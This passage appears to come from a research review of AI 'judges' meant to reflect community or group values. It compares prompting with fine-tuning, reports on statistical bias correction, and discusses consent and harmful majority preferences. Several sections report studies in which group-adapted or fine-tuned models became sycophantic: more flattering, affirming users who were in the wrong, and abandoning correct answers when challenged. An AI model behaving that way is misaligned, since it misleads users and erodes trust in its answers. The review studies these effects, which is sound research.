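The first point of disagreement about these remedies is whether a good enough prompt can do what changing a model's weights does. If it can, a community only has to write a document, rather than collect thousands of judgments and find a model whose weights it can change. The most useful evidence comes from studies that try both approaches on the same data.

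### A test on Reddit communities

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan et al., 2026) tested whether models can recognise the comments that an online community values. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities devoted to gaming, science, questions and answers, advice or politics. Half the sampled comments from each community had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in its top 5%, and half had scores in its bottom 70%. The models had to tell the two groups apart.

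Some models received only a prompt. Others were trained on 80% of the comments, about 4,000 per community. The trained models included encoders, which are small models that classify a text instead of writing an answer. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, three examples from the community | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, community description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
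| Fine-tuned 4B language models, comment only | 0.64–0.65 |
| Fine-tuned 4B language models, same added context | 0.70–0.71 |
| Logistic regression, one per community | 0.69 |
| Best encoder, all communities pooled | 0.73 |
| Best encoder, one per community | 0.74 |

Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat every prompt. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.56, and GPT-5-mini, a model built to reason, never scored above 0.57.

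With plain prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars understand. It also accepted some comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of an expert community's standards of evidence. Prompts that asked for reasoning or listed ten basic human values cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points. But AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks valued comments above others, hardly improved, so these prompts mainly made the models more likely to approve comments.

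### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

The trained models learned from thousands of labelled comments per community, while each prompt contained at most three. The prompted models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) also date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than current ones.

The prompt's wording may explain many of the misses. The question was whether a comment would reach the top 5% in its community, but half the test comments had done so. A model that expected only 5% of the comments to qualify would approve few of them, however well it understood the community. The trained models could learn the true proportion from their training data.

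There is also a problem with the AUROC figures. The prompted models answered only HIGH or LOW, and for a judge that gives only labels,

AUROC = (share of valued comments labelled HIGH + share of other comments labelled LOW) / 2

A judge that labels 20% of the valued comments HIGH and 96% of the others LOW scores 0.58. If it gave probabilities instead, ranking the comments correctly within each label could raise its score.

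The fine-tuned language models seem to have had that advantage. The best one had an AUROC of 0.71 but an F1 of only 0.49. F1 combines the share of valued comments that a judge finds with the share of its HIGH labels that are correct. When half the test comments are valued, labels with an AUROC of 0.71 must have an F1 of at least 0.59, so Goyal and colleagues probably calculated this model's AUROC from probabilities rather than labels.

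On F1, which compares the labels themselves, GPT-4o scored 0.48 when its prompt listed the human values, so the small fine-tuned language models had no clear lead over it. The encoders scored higher, at 0.67 to 0.72, but they also received measures of each comment's style, such as politeness and reading ease.

Upvotes are an imperfect measure of values too. A comment's score depends partly on when it appeared and how many people saw it, and early votes can attract more votes. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so the trained models learned what these communities liked about a decade ago. Training may still be the better way to predict votes, but the result is weak evidence of how a religious community would judge advice about a mortgage.

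### Newer data and fuller prompts

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) used Reddit posts from 6,919 communities, dated December 2020 to September 2025. In one task, a model read a profile of a community and tried to pick the reply its members had preferred, usually from about four. DeepSeek-V3, the best of 17 prompted models, was right 40% of the time and GPT-4o 39%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Models did best when the prompt contained raw conversations from the community and worst when it contained only basic facts. They were less accurate for small communities than for popular ones.

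Lin and Wei compared prompting with training on a different task, predicting individuals' answers to social surveys. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the Reddit preferences and compared it with a prompt containing statements by people who shared the individual's demographic details. Training did better than the prompt on most subjects but worse on social inequality, and combining them did not reliably beat either alone. Because the two methods used different data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

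*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same questions, though its prompts contained no examples. The models had to predict the most common answer that an American demographic group gave to a survey question. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 53.5% to 67.7%. GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% with only a prompt, so a stronger model nearly made up for the lack of training. But when each kind of answer counted equally, GPT-4.1 scored only 49.0%, compared with 67.5% for the fine-tuned model.

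Reinforcement learning worked best on this task. Llama wrote out its reasoning and received a reward only when its final answer was correct, which raised its accuracy to 72.3%. Reasoning may therefore help more when a model has trained on it than when a prompt asks for it. Reinforcement learning also matched the other kinds of fine-tuning with only 25% to 30% of the training examples, which would help a community that has few judgments to train on.

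Llama's lead over GPT-4.1 was less certain on a second dataset, where models decided whether a value such as the right to life supported or opposed an action. Llama trained with reinforcement learning scored 81.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 76.5%, but GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead, 72.3% to 71.6%, when each kind of answer counted equally.

### What training adds

A trained judge may do better because it has learned a community's values or because it has learned the task. In Goyal and colleagues' test, the best encoder trained on one community at a time beat the best prompt by 0.12, and the same encoder trained on all 15 communities together beat it by 0.11. Much of the benefit of training therefore came from patterns the communities share, such as what a popular Reddit comment looks like.

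The remaining 0.01 probably understates how much the communities differ, because the pooled encoder was trained on 15 times as many comments and could often identify the community from a comment's subject. The communities did reward different things. Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice communities but counted against a comment in the gaming ones. A better check would be to train an encoder on one community's comments and test it on another's, but Goyal and colleagues don't report such a test.

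An experiment with real users had a similar result. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama assistant
- an assistant whose prompt described the person
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings that also learned a separate set of numbers for each person

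People preferred both fine-tuned models to the prompted one, but the personal numbers added little to pooled training. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, sometimes with a summary of their preferences, but not their ratings. Using a 70B model instead of an 8B one made little difference.

Fine-tuning also made the replies longer, more flattering and more focused on building a relationship with the user. Raters tend to reward these traits whatever their own values, so part of the fine-tuned models' lead may come from these traits rather than from representing people more faithfully.

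### Dozens of examples against training

The fairest way to compare prompting with training would be to put many of a person's judgments in one model's prompt and train another model on the same judgments. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that came close to this. Every team received the same ratings and had to predict how particular people would rate new texts. The tasks were detecting irony, sarcasm and paraphrase, and deciding whether one statement follows from another.

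Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They applied the Spectrum Tuning described earlier to the base model Gemma 3 12B, then fine-tuned the model on each contest dataset. Each prompt included an average of 16 to 35 ratings from the person whose ratings it was predicting. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows the error in predicting individuals, where lower is better.

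| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and many examples | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Many examples, no training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Training, one example | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

The untrained model with many examples did about as well as the full system on paraphrase and inference. Training clearly helped on irony and sarcasm, and the untrained model's irony predictions were worse than always giving the most frequent answer.

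The amount of training data may explain the difference. The paraphrase and inference datasets each had four raters and about 1,500 ratings, while the irony dataset had 506 raters and about 60,000. In the sarcasm dataset, each rater supplied about 29 training ratings, and the prompt already contained nearly all of them, so the benefit of training must have come mostly from other people's ratings, as in the Reddit test.

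Examples in the prompt still mattered after training. On paraphrase, the model had trained on 400 ratings from each person and the prompt identified the person by number, yet cutting the examples to one nearly doubled the error. The prompt was more useful than the weights for learning how a particular person judged. A larger model also helped. An untrained 27B version closed about half the gap on irony and sarcasm.

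Two other entries show how much the result depends on the method. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that came second overall by putting ten of each person's ratings in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. Its error on irony was 0.300, close to the winner's 0.289. But on paraphrase and inference, where examples in the prompt had matched one kind of training, a team that fine-tuned an encoder on each person's ratings had errors of 0.080 and 0.124, far below those of Sorensen and Choi's system.

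None of these tasks concerns values, and the paraphrase and inference tests had only 50 texts each. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), where the task is closer to judging chatbots, putting up to 80 human-labelled cases in the prompt of a GPT-4o-mini judge improved it only slightly. A small statistical correction to the judge's scores, fitted to the same cases, worked better. This was one run with a small, older model, but it is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that gains levelled off after four examples.

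### How answers hang together

A judge can be nearly right about each question and still misrepresent how a group's views relate to each other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the small model Phi-3 answer for a group in two ways. The first was a prompt telling it to answer as, for example, a German or a conservative. The second was OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA adapters for Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts from forums such as AskAGerman. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups, 500 times per question.

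Fine-tuning came closer than prompting to the frequencies of people's answers, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompted model gave the same answer all 500 times for 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, compared with 25 for the fine-tuned model.

The ranking can reverse when the test measures how answers to different questions are related. Suppose members of three Muslim communities say whether they accept mortgages and student loans that charge interest. Each cell below gives the share who accept the mortgage, then the share who accept the student loan.

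| Community | Real answers | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40%, 40% | 40%, 60% | 30%, 30% |
| Second | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 40%, 40% |
| Third | 60%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Average error | | 6.7 points | 10 points |
| Correlation between the two questions | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Model X is closer to the real frequencies, but it predicts that the community most open to mortgages is the least open to student loans. Model Y underestimates every figure but correctly predicts how views on the two kinds of loan are related. A developer who checked only the average error would choose Model X, even though it gets the combination of views wrong for the first and third communities.

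Williams and colleagues calculated such correlations for every pair of questions with ordered answers, using the average answers of the ten groups, and compared the results with the human pattern. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no resemblance. Prompting scored 0.158 and fine-tuning 0.090, both far below the 0.999 match between two random halves of the real respondents. When the researchers combined questions into broad topics, prompting scored 0.240 and fine-tuning −0.018. Prompting's lead is uncertain, because on individual questions the fine-tuned model's correlations were closer in size to the human ones.

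The models answered each question separately, so the study measures how views vary between groups, not whether one person's answers are consistent with each other. The choice of model is a larger concern, because reversing the order of the answer options moved Phi-3's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly ten times the difference between the two methods' distances. Williams and colleagues used each order half the time to reduce this effect. They trained the adapters on forum posts rather than survey answers like those in SubPOP, so better training data might have given fine-tuning a larger lead on frequencies.

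### A fair comparison

To settle the question, researchers would have to give both approaches the same judgments, as the contest did, but on questions of value. For the mortgage judge, they could ask observant Sunni Muslims and the general public to compare the same pairs of chatbot replies. The pairs on which the two majorities differ would be the distinctive cases. The researchers would keep some questions and some members out of the data given to the judges, then proceed as follows:

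1. Give each method the same 8, 64 or 512 member judgments, either as examples in the prompt or as training data.
2. Use one current open model for both methods, and also prompt the strongest closed model available.
3. Ask every judge for the percentage of members who would prefer each reply, so that no method gains from a different form of answer.
4. Repeat the test with another group's judgments, and with judgments pooled from several groups.
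5. Score the distinctive cases separately, and check whether the judge's answers to related questions vary together as members' answers do.

The test would have to be large. If one case in ten is distinctive, 1,000 test cases contain about 100. Suppose the prompted judge gets 60% of these right and the trained judge 70%. The margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 13 points, so the result could be chance. With 4,000 cases, about 400 of them distinctive, the margin would fall to about 7 points. (Both figures treat the two judges' mistakes as independent.)

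If the trained judge's lead disappeared with 512 examples in the prompt, the shorter prompts would have contained too little information. If the lead remained on distinctive cases, but only when the judge had trained on the right group's data, the judge would be learning something about the group's values from training that it could not learn from examples in a prompt. If training on another group's judgments worked just as well, the judge would have learned how to compare replies, but not what observant Sunni Muslims value.

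## What happens when these judges are put to use

Researchers mostly score judges by how often they agree with members of the group whose values the judges are meant to apply. That agreement is useful only if it leads to something else, such as a chatbot that members like or an accurate estimate of their opinions. The second point of disagreement is whether judges that match a group more closely are better for these purposes.

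Training amplifies whatever the judge rewards, so a judge that rewards what a group's members prefer should produce a chatbot they prefer. The counterargument is that the group's verdicts reflect more than its values, and training may pass those other influences on to the chatbot too.

### Side effects of matching a group

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, researchers looked for such side effects. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The researchers took four small assistants (Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) and adapted each one to 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods, which made 156 versions:

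- a one-line prompt stating which group the user belongs to
- fine-tuning on replies that take the group's side
- DPO, using pairs in which the preferred reply takes the group's side and the rejected reply takes another

The training data came from Pew surveys. A language model turned each survey question into a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. The group's most common answer always counted as its side. The table shows how often, on average, the four adapted models favored that answer on about 265 new questions.

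| Group | Not adapted | Prompt | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 38% | 39% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| Never married | 40% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| Married or partnered | 40% | 41% | 44% | 45% |
| All 13 groups | 40% | 41% | 45% | 47% |

DPO helped most, and the prompt barely helped. The gain from DPO was about three times as large for women as for men, and almost twice as large for Democrats as for Republicans, even though the groups in each comparison had the same number of training pairs. The models learned about particular groups. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, models trained with DPO for one group chose that group's answer 41% of the time, compared with 29% before training and 28% for models trained for the other group.

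The researchers then tested the models on tasks that never named a group. In one, the models replied to 200 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how strongly it affirmed the poster. In other tests, the user hinted at an answer to a factual question, or challenged a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

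Only three of the seven measures differed between groups by more than chance would explain: affirming the author and the two measures of giving way to a challenge. The DPO versions for Democrats averaged 2.93 for affirmation, compared with 2.66 for Republicans. When challenged, the versions for Democrats dropped a correct answer for a wrong one on 10% of questions, and those for Republicans did so on 13%.

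Misleading hints lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points in the prompted versions, 5.1 in the DPO versions and 7.6 in the fine-tuned versions. DPO matched groups better than fine-tuning and, on this measure, did less harm. Averaging all seven measures into one score would hide at least half of the changes, because some measures rose while others fell.

Some of this apparent sycophancy may be the models applying a group's views to new cases, as a faithful judge should. One author had left work for five hours when his grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democratic version of OLMo 3 excused him and blamed the employer, while the Republican version defended workplace rules. For both versions, the most similar training example was about cutting working hours for family, a question the two parties answered differently. That similarity doesn't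 prove the example caused the replies.

The study tested chatbots rather than judges, but its training pairs are the ones a judge would produce if it always correctly backed each group's majority. The side effects can therefore appear even when the verdicts are right about the majority. The results don't show whether a judge adapted this way becomes sycophantic, or whether group members would like the adapted chatbots more. The researchers also trained each version only once. They didn't include a version trained on randomly assembled groups, which would have shown how much of the change comes from training on one-sided replies of any kind.

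### How far the effects spread

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, found effects on topics that the training data didn't cover. They trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. Each simulated user preferred the reply with the most support in their party.

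On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 41% of the time for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS 20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. When the researchers removed a whole subject, such as foreign policy, from the training data and tested the models on it, the Qwen models still differed on 34% to 40% of questions. Results for the other two families were less consistent. Random variation in training might explain some of these differences, but probably not most. In a single run with a smaller Qwen model, training both copies on feedback from the whole population reduced how often they differed from 32% to 4%.

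With real ratings, the differences between groups were smaller. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts. They trained seven models separately on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic replies than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on toxicity ratings also improved emotional awareness, and vice versa, but the differences between groups didn't carry over. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed no significant difference in emotional awareness.

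The contrast may come from how the studies treated disagreement. Ali and colleagues kept every rating, and people in the same group often disagreed. The other two studies gave each group a single opinion on every question. If so, a judge that reports how members are split would be safer to train on than one that always gives the majority view. The evidence is thin, though, because Ali and colleagues tested only two qualities and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

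Their comparison of ways to combine ratings supports the same conclusion. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when using the majority's rating and 0.039 when using only cases where all raters agreed.

### Whether members prefer the result

Very few studies test how well a judge matches members' judgments, use that judge to train a chatbot, and then have the same members rate the chatbot's answers. None of the studies discussed here does all three.

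Agarwal and colleagues came closest. People in India and Japan preferred replies from the team's trained chatbots, but nobody had first checked the preferences inferred from surveys against group members' own verdicts. Kirk and colleagues brought back the people who had supplied the ratings, but tailored models to individuals rather than groups.

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), a study in Singapore, adapting a model raised its accuracy in predicting the values of Malay residents aged 35 to 44 from 38% to 57%. Three Singaporeans or long-term residents then compared pairs of replies. An AI judge agreed with them on which reply was better about as well as they agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.57 against 0.55). Its agreement with them fell to 0.32 on whether a reply suited the person it was meant to represent. AI judges may therefore be least reliable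 at judging this fit, which matters most here.

Other researchers use AI judges for the final evaluation. Lin and Wei had three models vote on which replies best suited a Reddit community, and *CRISP*'s best-of-N gains on its own test depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The risk is that an AI judge may share the faults of the judge used in training. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a small model trained on a general reward model's scores did well with an AI judge, but people gave it the second-lowest ratings and often found its answers wordy and incomplete.

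Newer judges don't remove the need to ask people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict how people rate personalized replies correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a judge, did about as well. The paper concludes that ideally the user should do the judging.

Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers add context to misleading posts, could supply the missing evidence. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training models on the volunteers' ratings. Volunteers already rate AI-written notes, but *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that most who rate an early version don't return to rate the revised one, so it is hard to tell whether a revision satisfied the people who asked for it.

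### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A developer who only needs to know what a group thinks on average can leave the judge unchanged. Members label a small sample of cases, and the developer uses their labels to correct the judge's estimate. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, do this separately for each group:

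group estimate = members' average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled cases − judge's average on labelled cases)

The members' average comes from the labelled cases, and λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count. A constant bias in the verdicts cancels out because it shifts both of the judge's averages by the same amount.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often observant Sunni Muslims would approve of a chatbot's answers about money. The judge approves 50% of 1,000 answers. Members of the group label another 100 answers and approve 62, while the judge approves 48 of the same 100. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 62% + (50% − 48%) = 64%, which is 14 points above the judge's own figure.

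The judge's verdicts still make the estimate more precise. An estimate from the 100 labels alone would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points. Adding the verdicts reduces this to about 8 points if the judge and the members disagree on only 16 of the 100 answers (15 that only the members approve and one that only the judge approves).

A random sample may include very few people from a small group. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore collect the first 100 labels at random and use them to learn how the judge's error varies with a rater's age, gender and other details. They then collect 100 more labels, mostly from the kinds of people for whom they expect the largest errors. To avoid distorting the estimate, they weight each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a label with a 10% chance counts three times as much as one with a 30% chance.

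They tested this on people's ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. The table shows GPT-5.2's average error in percentage points for all three age groups combined and for people aged 50 or over, the group with the largest error.

| Method | Politeness, all | Politeness, 50+ | Offensiveness, all | Offensiveness, 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, given the rater's profile | 7.0 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
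| Judge alone, given examples | 7.5 | 16.3 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Corrected with a random sample | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected with a targeted sample | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Correction made a large difference on offensiveness, where the judge was badly biased, but little on politeness. Targeting slightly improved the estimates for older people but made them worse on average across age groups. A random sample is therefore the better default, unless the developer cares most about the group on which the judge performs worst.

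Targeting also works only when errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found no reliable differences in two further datasets, on irony and hate speech, so they didn't try targeting there. The method also collects more labels from any group that is hard to predict, even when the cause is disagreement among its members rather than bias.

### Why training is harder to correct

The correction fixes the average without correcting individual verdicts. In the example, the developer learns that the judge is 14 points too strict, but not which of the 1,000 answers it wrongly rejected. Adding the same amount to every answer's score wouldn't help, because the gaps between scores would stay the same.

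Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss instead:

corrected loss = loss on the judge's verdicts − estimated error

The method estimates the judge's error on pairs of answers that both people and the judge have labelled, by subtracting the loss on the people's verdicts from the loss on the judge's. If the human-labelled answers came from a different chatbot, the method also reweights those pairs to match the new chatbot. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, it did nearly as well as training entirely on human labels.

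The difficulty is noise. Training changes a model in many small steps, and each step needs its own correction from a few human labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that, except in a special case, the noise in a fully corrected step can't fall below a level set by the number of human labels, however many AI verdicts the developer adds. They therefore remove only part of the bias. When AI verdicts are plentiful, the best share to remove is

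a = B² / (B² + S / n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias in that step, n is the number of human labels, and S is the noise in each human label that the judge's verdict doesn't explain. If B is 0.3 and S is 1, the best share is 90% with 100 labels but only 47% with 10. A small community that can supply few labels would have to accept about half of the judge's bias.

Frankel and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier correction methods in tests with models up to the size of Llama 3.2 3B. Neither team tried to correct a judge for a particular group. That would probably be harder, because a small sample contains few of the distinctive cases that such a judge gets wrong.

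### Whether to reproduce harmful preferences

A judge can match a group's values and still give verdicts that a developer may not want to train on. If most members of a community prefer an answer that advises a landlord to turn away tenants of another religion, a faithful judge will pick that answer too.

One argument for letting a judge apply a group's harmful preferences is that people disagree about what is harmful. In *CuBEs* (2026), people in 12 cultures judged whether AI systems had shown certain problem behaviors. The majorities in all 12 cultures agreed on only one of 11 questions, and on four questions some cultures gave the opposite verdict to others. A developer who removes a group's "harmful" preferences therefore applies somebody else's standard, which is the problem a faithful judge is supposed to correct. If the judge is used for research, removing those preferences would also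 hide the prejudice that the researcher needs to measure.

The argument against this is that the consequences also fall on people who have no vote, such as the rejected tenant and members of other communities who use the same chatbot. Training also strengthens the majority's view at the expense of members who disagree. Törnberg and colleagues also describe a risk to society. In their simulation, users chose the chatbots closest to their politics, and the chatbots then learned from those users and moved further apart politically. An earlier experiment found that people's party predicts which chatbot they choose, but nobody has tested whether people choose along party lines between models trained on different parties' feedback.

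Automatic filters don't solve this problem. SCPO gives less weight to strong disagreement with the global model, but such disagreement measures how unusual an opinion is, not how harmful it is. SCPO could therefore reduce the weight of a harmless minority custom without reducing that of a widely shared prejudice.

Some harmful verdicts may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often rate answers without having a stable opinion. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer should therefore ask a community's members the same question again, in different words, before concluding that the community holds a harmful view.

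The developer can resolve much of the dispute by separating measurement from training. A judge that measures opinion should report the preference about tenants accurately. When its verdicts train a chatbot, the developer can put any limits in a separate written rule, so that members can see which of their preferences the developer has overruled and object. Someone still has to choose the limits, but that choice is no longer hidden inside the judge.

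### Simulating people who have not agreed to it

Ali and colleagues told their participants that the ratings would help train future language models. Many other projects use poll answers or Reddit comments from people who never agreed to such use.

Defenders of this practice can point out that opinion researchers have always described groups without asking every member. Mehrotra and colleagues stress that they estimate group averages, not how any one person thinks. Requiring consent from a whole community would also have a drawback, because a judge would apply its default values to every community that hadn't consented.

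Critics can reply that answering a poll doesn't mean agreeing to let a machine judge on one's behalf, and that 100 volunteers can't consent for a whole religion. The objection is stronger when a judge imitates individuals, as in a simulated panel of known members. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that demographic details could identify people who supply labels, and this risk is greatest in small communities. Targeted sampling also requires the most work from the groups that models serve worst, who are often already marginalized, and the same researchers say pay should reflect this.

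They also warn against replacing people with a demographic prompt. When GPT-5.2 used such a prompt to rate offensiveness for people aged 35 to 49, its confidence interval missed the group's real average in all 20 trials.

The remedy affects how easily members can withdraw their examples. A developer can delete someone's examples from a prompt at once, but must retrain a fine-tuned judge to remove their influence. A community with doubts could start by supplying labels only for correcting estimates, since those labels never have to go into the judge's prompt or training data.
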